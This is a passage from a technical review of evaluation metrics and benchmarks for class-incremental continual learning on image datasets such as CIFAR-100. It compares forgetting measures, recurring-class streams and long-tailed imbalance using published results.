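If a method classifies new classes about as well as old ones, the last term is close to zero and the measures agree. They nearly agreed on the equal split, at 1.79 and 1.70. Task forgetting compares accuracy on the same images before and after the model learns later tasks, but the classifier has more wrong answers to choose from the second time.

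### Why average accuracy can rise while the final model gets worse

Average accuracy depends on how many classes there are in the early tests. Take ten classes in five tasks, and suppose that a classifier scores 100% with one class and loses four points for each class added. It always finishes at 64%:

| Classes per task | Accuracy after each task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 100, 96, 92, 88, 64 | 88 |
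| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 96, 88, 80, 72, 64 | 80 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80, 76, 72, 68, 64 | 72 |

SemiRealCL has random task sizes like these, which could explain why its average accuracy was higher than the equal split's even though its last-task accuracy was 7.5 points lower. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 1.68 points over the five SemiRealCL runs and 0.01 on the equal split, as expected if early task sizes affect average accuracy. RealCL, which has no easy early tests, scored lowest.

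The order of the classes can have the same effect without any change in task size. *AIR* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests a method, also called AIR, that keeps its image features fixed and calculates its classifier with an exact formula, so the final classifier is the same as if it had received all the data at once. The test used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 500 times as many training images as the rarest. AIR's final accuracy was 78.65% whether the rare classes came first, the common classes came first, or the order was random, but its average accuracy was 79.01%, 89.09% and 82.96% respectively. The ten-point spread in average accuracy comes entirely from which classes were in the early tests.

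Methods can also rank differently on the two accuracy measures. When rare classes came first, GACL, an earlier method with an exact formula, had a higher average accuracy than LUCIR, which replays stored images (74.01% vs. 69.21%), but a lower last-task accuracy (63.16% vs. 73.77%). GACL might therefore suit someone who needs a usable model throughout training, but LUCIR is the better choice if only the final model matters.

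Average accuracy also gives some credit to a method that remembers nothing. If a network gets every image of the latest task right and all others wrong, its accuracy after task $t$ is $1/t$, and its average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

Real results for naive fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, from *Class-Incremental Learning: A Survey* (2023), are close to this, especially when there are many tasks:

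| Number of tasks | Average accuracy if only the latest task survives | Measured average accuracy | Measured last-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 17.59 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 26.25 | 9.09 |
| 5 | 45.7 | 37.90 | 17.07 |

The network here has an average accuracy of 38% even though it can recognize little beyond its last 20 classes.

### Comparing scores across settings

Last-task accuracy is the safest basis for comparing the equal split, SemiRealCL and RealCL, because all three end with the same 100 classes, the same test images and the same training images overall. Any difference in the final score must come from how the images were divided, how the method handled that division, or chance.

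Average accuracy and the forgetting measures are suitable for comparing methods on the same fixed sequence of tasks. Comparing results across settings requires a reference point for each stage. One option is to train a joint model on all the data up to each task, measure its accuracy $J_t$, and average the gap $J_t - A_t$. Five easy classes would raise both $J_t$ and $A_t$, so the gap would exclude most of the effect of the growing number of classes. This requires an extra joint training run for every task.

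### Forgetting or a harder question?

Backward transfer comes from task-incremental learning, where this problem hardly exists. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 20-task test on CIFAR-100, an image from task 1 always has five possible labels, whereas in a class-incremental test it would have five at first and 100 at the end.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, argue that the usual forgetting measure is misleading in class-incremental tests for this reason. It mixes the loss of old knowledge with the growing difficulty of the test. They propose to hold the set of possible answers fixed. Cumulative accuracy, $b_k^t$, is the accuracy of the model trained up to task $t$ on all images from the first $k$ tasks, when it may only choose among the classes of those tasks. Cumulative forgetting is the highest value this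 accuracy has reached minus its current value:

$$f_k^t = \max_{i \le t} b_k^i - b_k^t$$

They trained a replay method on CIFAR-100, with an extra round of training on the balanced memory after each task to correct the bias towards new classes. The two measures gave very different results, in percentage points:

| Stored images per class | Usual forgetting, 10 tasks | Cumulative forgetting, 10 tasks | Usual forgetting, 20 tasks | Cumulative forgetting, 20 tasks |
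|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main reason for low accuracy in class-incremental learning. After ten tasks, a method that stored 20 images per class finished with 40.6% accuracy, compared with 66.8% when it could keep every image. They attribute much of that gap to tasks not helping each other as they would if the network learned them together.

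Cumulative forgetting separates two things that the usual measure combines, but a low value doesn't mean that a method works. With five images per class and 20 tasks, cumulative forgetting was only 1.1 points, yet final accuracy was 12.5%. This is partly because cumulative forgetting counts only falls from a starting value. If the model begins to mistake cats for cows as soon as cows are added, that confusion already lowers the starting value, which comes from the first test that includes both, so it never counts as a fall. Many people would still call it forgetting, since the model used to label those cats correctly. The usual measure counts the error but overstates how much knowledge the model has lost, while the cumulative measure leaves the error out.

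### Uneven forgetting within a task

Every score so far averages over classes, and classes from the same task can have very different fates. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other 50 in smaller groups, with 20 stored images per class. The first 50 classes had similar accuracy when the network had just learned them, but they were far apart by the end. Xu and colleagues measured each class's loss relative to its starting accuracy:

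$$\delta_c = \frac{A_c^{\text{start}} - A_c^{\text{end}}}{A_c^{\text{start}}}$$

Classes that resembled later ones were forgotten more, with correlations between similarity and forgetting of 0.43 to 0.64. For example, a network that knows "male" and "dog" and then learns "female" is more likely to forget "male" than "dog".

*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) tested whether some classes are forgotten more than others across many class orders. It sampled 1,200 training stages on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different class orders, task sizes and memory sizes, always storing the same share of each class. Forgetting was measured as the fraction of its original accuracy that a class lost. The average gap between the most and least forgotten class was 0.55 to 0.71. A gap of 0.6 could mean that one class lost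 70% of its original accuracy while another lost 10%. On average, the more forgotten half of the classes lost 0.25 to 0.28 more than the other half.

Some of this unevenness is chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and a class's measured accuracy can easily be five points too high or too low. Picking out the extremes also exaggerates the gap. But noise of that size would produce a difference of only about 0.1 between the two halves, so most of the unevenness is probably real.

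The cause is less certain. Tamajo and colleagues found that similarity to new classes, as Xu and colleagues measured it, predicted forgetting poorly by the third task on TinyImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.25. The difference between the training signal from a class's stored images and the signal its full set of images would have given was a better predictor, with rank correlations of about 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.56 and 0.68 on TinyImageNet. They note that this does not prove causation. Whatever the cause, models do not retain classes equally well just because each class has the same number of places in memory, and a benchmark that reports only averages hides this even when its data are perfectly balanced.

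An average can also rise while accuracy on some classes falls. When Fang and colleagues tested AIR on a Si-Blurry stream, in which only some classes recur, accuracy on old classes rose by 5.56 points on average. The recurring classes gained 11.93 points, and the others lost 2.77. *When Classes Evolve* (2026) deals with a similar problem by treating every gain in accuracy as zero.

### Measures that expose imbalance

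The simplest remedy is to report accuracy for each class, $a_{t,c}$, after each test. The mean over classes, called the macro average, gives rare and common classes equal weight, which matters when some classes have more test examples than others. On CIFAR-100's balanced test set, the macro average equals ordinary accuracy.

Macro F1 is more informative because it also penalizes a class for attracting images that belong elsewhere. For each class, it combines correct predictions ($TP$), images of other classes wrongly given this label ($FP$) and images of this class that the model missed ($FN$):

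$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. Suppose a network is biased towards a recent class. It labels 90 of that class's 100 images correctly, but also gives the label to 90 images from other classes. Its accuracy on the class is 90%, but the F1 score is only 64%. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with common classes first, the replay method PRS had a last-task accuracy of 64.45% and a macro F1 of 59.03%.

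Worst-class accuracy, $\min_c a_{T,c}$, shows whether there is any class the model no longer recognizes. It is noisy because it is the lowest of many uncertain estimates. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on each of 100 classes, the lowest score measured on 100 test images per class would typically be about 48%. The average accuracy of the ten worst classes would be less noisy.

When classes recur, last-task accuracy depends partly on which classes happened to be in the final task. Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, therefore measure missing-class accuracy. If $M_t$ is the set of classes that appeared before task $t$ but are absent from it, then

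$$\text{MCA}_t = \frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{c \in M_t} a_{t,c}$$

In an ordinary class-incremental test, this score is the accuracy on all old classes. In a stream with recurrence, it shows whether the model still recognizes a class while that class is absent. If every RealCL task on CIFAR-100 contains all 100 classes, as CLARE's results suggest, no class is ever absent, so $M_t$ is empty and the score is undefined.

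Finally, all of these scores usually come from tests at the end of a task, so they can miss periods during training when the model does much worse. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tracked accuracy on the first of five tasks throughout training. Even when the network could retrain on all the earlier data, accuracy dropped sharply at the start of each new task and then recovered. Such a drop could be serious for a system in use during training.

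Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already suggested testing more often than once per task, in the extreme after every training example. The area under the accuracy curve, or $A_{\text{AUC}}$, summarizes tests of this kind. With $S$ tests during the stream and $C_s$ the set of classes seen by test $s$, it is

$$A_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{c \in C_s} a_{s,c}$$

Fang and colleagues test after every 1,000 new images, which gives about 50 tests on CIFAR-100 instead of five. *MePo++* (2026) and *Online Versatile Incremental Learning* (2026) both report this score with final accuracy, because users may need a prediction at any moment. If the only tests are at the ends of equal-sized tasks, the score equals average accuracy and has the same weakness, which is that a stream that starts with few classes gets a higher score. It can also miss a drop in accuracy that ends before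 the next test. Some papers use the same initials for accuracy plotted against memory size, which is a different measure.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Last-task accuracy | How well the final model separates all the classes, including across different splits of the same data | Which classes fail, or when they began to |
| Average accuracy | Which method does better along one fixed sequence of tasks | Whether one setting is harder than another |
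| Average global forgetting | The difference between the first and last accuracy | Loss of any particular class or task |
| Backward transfer and the usual forgetting measure | Falls in accuracy on old tasks, including confusion with new classes | How much of the fall comes from having more possible answers |
| Cumulative forgetting | Loss of the ability to separate a fixed set of classes | Confusion present since the first test of that set |
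| Missing-class accuracy | Whether classes survive while they are absent | Anything about a stream in which no class is ever absent |
| Macro F1 | Bias towards some classes at the expense of others | Which classes are affected |
| Worst-class accuracy | Complete loss of a class | How widespread the problem is |
| Area under the accuracy curve | How useful the model is during training | Short drops between tests, or how hard one stream is compared with another |

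## What changes when old classes come back?

Naive fine-tuning forgets almost everything on a standard class-incremental benchmark but does much better when old classes return. In one stream of 500 tasks, naive fine-tuning scored within about 7 points of a method with a replay memory. But recurrence does not help every method. In a 2025 comparison, three methods designed for the standard test scored below naive fine-tuning once classes recurred.

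### The case against the ban on recurrence

Cossu and colleagues argued in 2021 that class-incremental tests are popular largely because they are convenient. Researchers can make one in minutes by splitting any labelled dataset into groups of classes. Outside the laboratory, however, a robot handles the same objects again and a self-driving car keeps encountering the same kinds of vehicle. They therefore think replay is seen as the most effective remedy for forgetting partly because of how these tests are designed.

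They also point out that how often a pattern recurs is a clue to how much it matters. A model may lose nothing by forgetting a pattern that never occurs again. The standard test removes this clue and gives every class the same weight in the final score.

In 2021 there was little evidence on how much recurrence would help. Cossu and colleagues cite a 2019 object-learning experiment by Stojanov and colleagues, in which even a little repetition improved accuracy and more repetition brought it close to that of joint training.

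### From no recurrence to full recurrence

Hemati and colleagues built a tool in 2023 that varies recurrence with a single number. Their slot-based generator takes a dataset with $C$ classes, a number of tasks $N$ and a number of slots per task $K$, and works as follows:

1. It cuts the images of each class into equal portions, so that there are enough portions to fill $K$ slots in each of the $N$ tasks.
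2. It fills the slots of each task with randomly drawn portions, each from a single class, and never uses a portion twice.
3. It puts any portions left over into the first task.

Each class then appears in $NK/C$ tasks. With $K = C/N$, every class appears once, which is the standard benchmark. With $K = C$, every class appears in every task. For CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, the settings in between look like this:

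| Slots per task ($K$) | Tasks in which each class appears | Images per appearance | Images per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 4 | 125 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 2,500 |

The last row is also roughly what RealCL seems to produce on this dataset. Changing $K$ doesn't change the size of the tasks, and the model still sees each image in exactly one task, so last-task accuracy is a fair basis for comparing the rows. However, the number of classes per task does rise with $K$.

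Hemati and colleagues tested five methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The replay method used reservoir sampling and stored 2,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 4,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Its lead over the other methods was large when no class recurred and shrank as $K$ grew. The other methods generally needed a lot of recurrence to catch up, so the memory would still have been useful if only a few classes had repeated.

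Learning without Forgetting (LwF) was the exception, improving steadily with recurrence on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, it soon caught up with replay and then overtook it. LwF stores no images. It keeps a copy of the network from before the current task and penalizes the new network when its outputs drift from the copy's, a technique called distillation. Anyone choosing between the two methods from the standard test alone would have picked replay, which has storage and privacy problems because it keeps old images.

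Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, gained much less. Hemati and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 100, and the weakest worked best. Strong penalties lowered accuracy to the level of naive fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the penalty adds little because recurrence already keeps the network fairly stable.

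### Hundreds of tasks

The slot-based generator cannot make very long streams because it uses each image only once. To make longer ones, Hemati and colleagues wrote a second generator that draws a new sample of images for each task, so images can return as well as classes. They used it to make a 500-task stream from CIFAR-100. Most classes first appeared in the first quarter of the stream, and after that each had a 20% chance of appearing in each task.

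Around task 100, replay was about 25 points ahead of naive fine-tuning. By task 500, the gap was 7 points. Replay had levelled off, while naive fine-tuning was still improving. Early in the stream, naive fine-tuning's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was absent. Later, the drops became smaller and its accuracy on absent classes rose.

Changes in the network's weights may explain this result. The early layers, which detect general features such as edges and textures, changed a lot at first and then settled. Only the later layers kept adapting to each new mix of classes. The 7-point gap applies to a stream in which all classes return equally often. When some classes returned far less often than others, replay kept a much larger lead on the rare ones.

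*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) studies even longer streams with a framework called SCoLe. Each task contains a few classes drawn at random from the full set, and each test covers all the classes. If a task has $C$ of the $N$ classes, a class returns every $N/C$ tasks on average. With two of CIFAR-10's ten classes per task, a class returns about every five tasks.

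They trained networks with plain gradient descent and one small change, called masking. When a network trains on cats and cows, ordinary training also lowers its scores for every absent class, which is a large part of why it stops predicting them. Masking leaves the outputs for absent classes alone. Accuracy rose over 500 to 1,000 tasks on all six datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most versions reached the accuracy of joint training, some of them without masking. None had shown any sign of accumulating knowledge over the first few tasks, which is when a standard benchmark would have ended.

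In another of their experiments, a network kept something useful from old classes that ordinary accuracy could not detect. The network learned five CIFAR-100 classes, then trained on unrelated tasks with scrambled images, returning to the original classes at regular intervals. Its accuracy on them collapsed between visits, even when it returned every five tasks. But its accuracy after a single pass of retraining rose with each visit.

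How often a class returns makes an enormous difference. Lesort and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 classes very different chances of appearing, and measured accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks:

| Chance of appearing in a task | Accuracy, standard network | Accuracy, largest network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

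A class in the third row appears one to ten times in the whole stream, much like a class in a standard benchmark, and the network forgets it just as thoroughly. The 41.4% in the first row is better than it looks, because joint training reached about 40% over all classes in the paper's main CIFAR-100 experiments, which used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

These results also suggest a way to use replay with less computation. On a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, Lesort and colleagues replayed only the classes that returned about once every 10 to 100 tasks. This increased training computation by 21%, while replaying every absent class would have increased it by 873%. It was also more accurate than using the same extra computation to replay randomly chosen classes.

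### Blurry streams

In a blurry stream, most images of a class arrive in one task and the rest are spread over the other tasks. *Rainbow Memory* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an online shop where sellers list most swimsuits in summer but a few all year round.

In a Blurry-M stream, M is the percentage of each task's images that come from other tasks' classes. In Blurry-10 on CIFAR-10, each of the five tasks has 10,000 images, with 4,500 from each of two main classes and 125 from each of the other eight. Every class is therefore present from the first task, and later tasks add more images but no new classes.

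On the standard split, accuracy falls as classes are added. In Blurry-10, where old classes come back, accuracy rises because every test covers the same ten classes and the model has seen more images of each class by each new test. With M at 30 the curve is flatter, which Bang and colleagues attribute to the smaller difference between main and minor classes. A rising curve in a blurry stream therefore does not show that a method has overcome forgetting.

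Their own method, Rainbow Memory, stores a mixture of typical and borderline images and augments them heavily. They tested it in online training, where the model sees each new image once unless it is stored, and in offline training, where it can train on the current task many times. The table gives last-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images. EWC also used a memory in these tests.

| Method | Online, no recurrence | Online, Blurry-10 | Offline, no recurrence | Offline, Blurry-10 |
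|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Memory | 66.3 | 71.1 | 61.9 | 76.9 |
| EWC with memory | 55.7 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| iCaRL | 40.7 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| BiC | 44.7 | 42.1 | 59.5 | 61.5 |

On Blurry-10, Rainbow Memory led EWC by more than 15 points online but trailed it slightly offline. Bang and colleagues explain that the choice of stored images matters less when the model can train on the whole current task repeatedly. Augmentation also accounts for much of the online lead. With the same augmentation, EWC scored 67.5%, and the gap fell to under 4 points.

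In the offline results, iCaRL had the highest average score without recurrence, narrowly ahead of EWC, but it was more than 21 points behind EWC in Blurry-10. The two methods therefore looked equivalent on the standard split but were far apart on a slightly blurred version of the same data. iCaRL may have fallen behind because it chooses its stored images when a class first appears, and most classes in Blurry-10 first appear with only 125 images.

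Newer work often uses Si-Blurry, short for stochastic incremental blurry. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) describes the procedure, which randomly splits the classes into a disjoint group and a blurry group, then randomly divides each group among the tasks. It then shuffles a fixed share of the blurry classes' images across all tasks.

With the usual Si-Blurry settings, half of the classes are blurry and 10% of their images are shuffled. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) uses these settings to test pre-trained models. On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, a blurry class would have about 460 images in its main task and about 10 in each of the others. Only about 4% of all images would fall outside their class's main task, so Si-Blurry with these settings tests quite mild recurrence.

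Task boundaries also matter less in such a stream. *FlyPrompt* (2026), which adds small expert modules to a model as it learns, reports no measurable benefit from adding them at known task boundaries instead of timing the additions automatically.

### Do rankings change?

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, compared methods at several levels of overlap between classes. Experience Replay (ER) is plain replay. DER++ also stores the network's earlier outputs for those images and trains the network to reproduce them. ER-ACE and ER-AML are their own methods, which stop new classes from disturbing what the network has learned about old ones. The measure of overlap is the average number of classes in each batch of ten new images, and the scores are final accuracy on CIFAR-10:

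| Classes per batch | ER | DER++ | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 |

With no overlap, ER beats DER++ by 2.8 points. With two classes per batch, ER loses by 5.4 points, and at the highest overlap they tie. Taken alone, these results look like a clear case where testing without overlap leads to choosing the wrong method.

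The ranking of ER and DER++ is uncertain. Caccia and colleagues also report a blurry experiment with the same memory size and about two classes per batch, in which ER scored 32.1% and DER++ 31.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The stream is also not a pure test of recurrence, since each class fades in, peaks and fades out only once. There is stronger evidence that ER-ACE and ER-AML beat both ER and DER++ at every level of overlap.

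Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, provide a second comparison, using online training on CIFAR-10 and averaging ten runs. With 500 stored images, the order of four replay methods changed almost completely:

| Method | No recurrence | Blurry-10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR, which augments stored images | 45.6 | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| CLS-ER, which keeps fast- and slow-changing copies of the network | 44.5 | 49.5 | 5.0 |
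| DER++ | 43.4 | 51.8 | 8.4 |
| ER | 42.3 | 50.4 | 8.1 |

When old classes came back, the simplest method, ER, rose from last place to second, and RAR fell from first to last. But only about three points separated the best method from the worst in either setting, and with 200 stored images ER came last in both. Recurrence seems able to reorder methods that were already close, so small leads on the standard test shouldn't be given much weight.

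### Methods that recurrence hurts

Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, found that whether recurrence helps depends heavily on the method. On CIFAR-100, they first used a standard test that starts with 50 classes and adds the other 50 in ten tasks of five. They then built a stream in which classes recur. It starts with half the images from the same 50 classes and continues with 99 tasks of at most 2,000 images, and every class has a 15% chance of appearing in each task.

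The reported metric is average accuracy, which is risky to compare across settings. Joint training was also run in both settings, and the last two columns use it as a reference.

| Method | Standard test | Recurring stream | Points below joint training, standard | Points below joint training, recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 73.9 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Naive fine-tuning | 14.2 | 36.2 | 59.7 | 33.6 |
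| MAS, which protects important weights | 45.9 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 20.5 |
| LwF | 47.9 | 45.7 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
| Weight Alignment, with 2,000 stored images | 42.7 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 19.4 |
| FeTrIL | 61.4 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| PASS | 62.1 | 30.2 | 11.8 | 39.6 |
| Horde | 62.9 | 54.4 | 11.0 | 15.4 |

PASS was one of the best methods on the standard test but scored 6 points below naive fine-tuning in the recurring stream. It stores no images and instead rehearses old classes using a prototype of each one. On the standard test, it can calculate a prototype from all the images of a class at once. In the recurring stream it may have only a small sample, and Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that distillation then carries the resulting errors forward. FeTrIL also uses prototypes but freezes its features after the first task, and it lost about half as much as PASS. Horde, their own method, combines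 several frozen networks and scored highest.

Some of the drop in performance may come from other differences between the two tests. The recurring stream has ten times as many tasks, its first task has half as much data, and the methods kept settings chosen for the standard test. Even so, PASS fell 32 points while joint training fell 4, which is strong evidence that the standard test overstated PASS's performance.

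The results also complicate the idea that recurrence makes replay less important. When classes recurred, Weight Alignment's lead over naive fine-tuning halved from 28.5 points to 14.2, as Cossu and colleagues would predict. But Weight Alignment, which uses a replay memory, also went from 19 points behind PASS, an alternative to replay that had relied on complete classes, to 20 points ahead.

The gains of naive fine-tuning and MAS depended on masking the classes absent from the current task, as in the SCoLe experiments. Masking is simple and needs no memory, but without it both methods collapsed into predicting recent classes.

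*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which classes recurred across streams of 50 tasks made from CIFAR-100, and entrants could not store any images. The winner scored 62.75%, and the runner-up 45.02%. The winning system trained two new networks for every task, 100 in all, and scored each class using the three latest tasks that had contained it. Recurrence makes this possible because several networks learn the same class alongside different sets of other classes. But the contest set no limit on computation at test time, so the result provides little evidence about methods that use little computation. The *Technical Report for the 5th CLVision Challenge at CVPR* (2025), by one of the entrants, shows that the next year's contest kept recurrence and added unlabelled images.

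### In defence of the harder test

Cossu and colleagues do not want to abandon the standard benchmark, which they credit with drawing researchers to the problem and helping them develop solutions quickly. Lesort and colleagues mention a more important advantage, which is that overlap between tasks cannot interfere with measuring forgetting if no class returns.

When classes return, a model can score well either by remembering them or by relearning them often. The network that Lesort and colleagues trained on scrambled images would have scored very well just after each visit to its five classes and very poorly just before the next. The standard test rules out relearning, so it measures what a method retains of a class that never comes back. That worst case also occurs in streams with recurring classes, where accuracy on SCoLe's rarest classes was near zero.

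This defence supports the standard test as a measure of retention, but not as a way to decide whether a system needs replay when most classes return every few tasks. In that setting, the test makes naive fine-tuning look much worse than it would be in use, and it can hide the weakness of a method like PASS. Si-Blurry streams can address both retention and the need for replay because some of their classes recur and others do not, but only if researchers score the two groups separately, as Fang and colleagues did for AIR.

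## What changes when classes and tasks are unequal in size?

When a few classes have most of the training images, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 can fall by 25 to 29 points. Joint training also loses about 32 points on such data, so the imbalance itself, rather than learning in stages, causes much of the drop. Changing only the number of classes per task does not affect joint training, but it can lower some methods' accuracy by 15 points.

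### A few large classes and many small ones

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, removed images from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet-Subset, a collection of larger photographs in 100 classes, so that class sizes decayed exponentially. Dai, Tang and Chauhan (2025), in *ViRN*, write out the usual rule, which for $C$ classes of equal original size $n$, numbered from 0, is

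$$n_i = n\,\rho^{\,i/(C-1)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest. Liu and colleagues mostly used $\rho = 0.01$. On CIFAR-100, each class then has about 4.5% fewer images than the one before it:

| Class, from largest to smallest | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1st | 500 |
| 25th | 164 |
| 50th | 51 |
| 75th | 16 |
| 100th | 5 |

The training set shrinks from 50,000 images to about 10,900. The 50 smallest classes have only 9% of these images but count for half of the score, because the test set stays balanced. Real data can be even more skewed. *Continual Learning in Real-Life Applications* (Graffieti, Borghi and Maltoni, 2022) runs a domain-incremental test on driving images that contain about 15,000 cars and 85 tricycles.

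Liu and colleagues arranged the classes in two ways. The ordered version runs from the largest classes to the smallest, as might happen if a team collected the easiest examples first. The shuffled version randomizes their order, so large and small classes share tasks. In both versions, the first task has 50 classes and the later tasks divide the remaining classes equally. With five later tasks, the last ten classes in the ordered version have about 62 images in total.

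### Do the rankings hold?

The study compared three methods that store 20 images per class. EEIL, Castro and colleagues' method, adds a second round of training on balanced data. LUCIR normalizes the classifier's weights so that larger weights do not bias predictions toward new classes. PODNET keeps the network's internal features close to those of its previous version. The table gives average accuracy when five tasks follow the first.

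| Method | CIFAR-100, balanced | CIFAR-100, ordered | CIFAR-100, shuffled | ImageNet-Subset, balanced | ImageNet-Subset, ordered | ImageNet-Subset, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PODNET | 63.15 | 44.07 | 34.64 | 70.13 | 58.78 | 49.69 |
| LUCIR | 61.15 | 42.69 | 35.09 | 67.21 | 52.91 | 45.80 |
| EEIL | 57.41 | 38.46 | 31.91 | 53.84 | 50.68 | 42.87 |

PODNET leads LUCIR by two points on balanced CIFAR-100 but trails it by less than half a point on the shuffled long-tailed version. On ImageNet-Subset, PODNET stays ahead throughout. Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods are less robust on long-tailed data, because their ranking now depends on the dataset.

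The reversal on CIFAR-100 depends on the number of tasks. PODNET is ahead again by a quarter of a point with ten tasks and by five points with 25. Liu and colleagues' statement that LUCIR wins on CIFAR-100 refers to a version that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, whereas the table shows LUCIR with its ordinary classifier.

LUCIR's lead over EEIL changes much more. On ImageNet-Subset, it shrinks from 13.4 points with balanced data to 2.9 with shuffled long-tailed data. With 25 tasks, it falls from 9.5 points to slightly below zero. Choosing LUCIR over EEIL based on the balanced results would therefore have gained little on the long-tailed stream.

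Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that works with all three methods. After ordinary training on each task, they retrain the classifier on batches that draw every class equally often, and learn a multiplier for each class's score. On shuffled CIFAR-100 with five tasks, this raised LUCIR to 39.40% and PODNET to 36.37%. On balanced data, the corrected PODNET was still a point ahead of the corrected LUCIR. LUCIR's three-point lead on the shuffled data is better evidence that the ranking reverses than the original half-point lead, although it shrinks to 0.3 points with 25 tasks.

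The correction helped on balanced data too, probably because a small memory leaves old classes outnumbered even there. The largest gain was 11.8 points, for EEIL on ImageNet-Subset with 25 tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried it on 100 classes from iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs in which class sizes are uneven to begin with. LUCIR scored 32.34%, and the correction added about 1.5 points.

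### How much of the fall comes from the data?

Joint training's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.64% to 36.94% when Liu and colleagues used a long-tailed training set instead of the balanced one. Forgetting cannot explain this 31.7-point loss, because joint training learns all classes at once. The long-tailed set had 78% fewer images, and they were spread very unevenly across classes.

Subtracting the methods' scores from the joint-training scores would be a mistake, because the methods' scores are average accuracies, which include the early tests. In the ordered version, PODNET's average accuracy of 44.07% is higher than the joint-training score, but it includes a first test on only the 50 largest classes.

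A fair comparison would use last-task accuracy and one extra training run, on a balanced set of the same reduced size. For CIFAR-100, this would be about 109 images of every class. Let $J$ be the accuracy of joint training and $S$ the last-task accuracy of a staged method. The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$J_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{tail}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{small}})}_{\text{fewer images}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{small}} - J_{\text{tail}})}_{\text{uneven classes}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{tail}} - S_{\text{tail}})}_{\text{learning in stages}}$$

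The subscripts stand for the full balanced set, the small balanced set and the long-tailed set. The 31.7 points are the sum of the first two parts, which can't be separated without $J_{\text{small}}$. To find out whether the balanced benchmark hides a weakness in a continual method, a researcher would compare the third part with $J_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{full}}$, the drop from learning in stages on the original data.

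Even then, joint training needs the same protection against favouring large classes as the staged methods, or its score will be lower than it could be. *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning* (Sakai and Hotta, 2026) contains a hint of this. Its staged method, which reduces the influence of large classes during training, scored 38.5% after the final task on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with the same type of network and the same ratio. That is above the 36.94% for joint training in 2022, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

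### Accuracy on long-tailed data now

For networks that learn from scratch, scores have not risen much since 2022. The 38.5% is Sakai and Hotta's best reported CIFAR-100 result, from a test that begins with half the classes. Their best result with 20 equal tasks is 36.2%.

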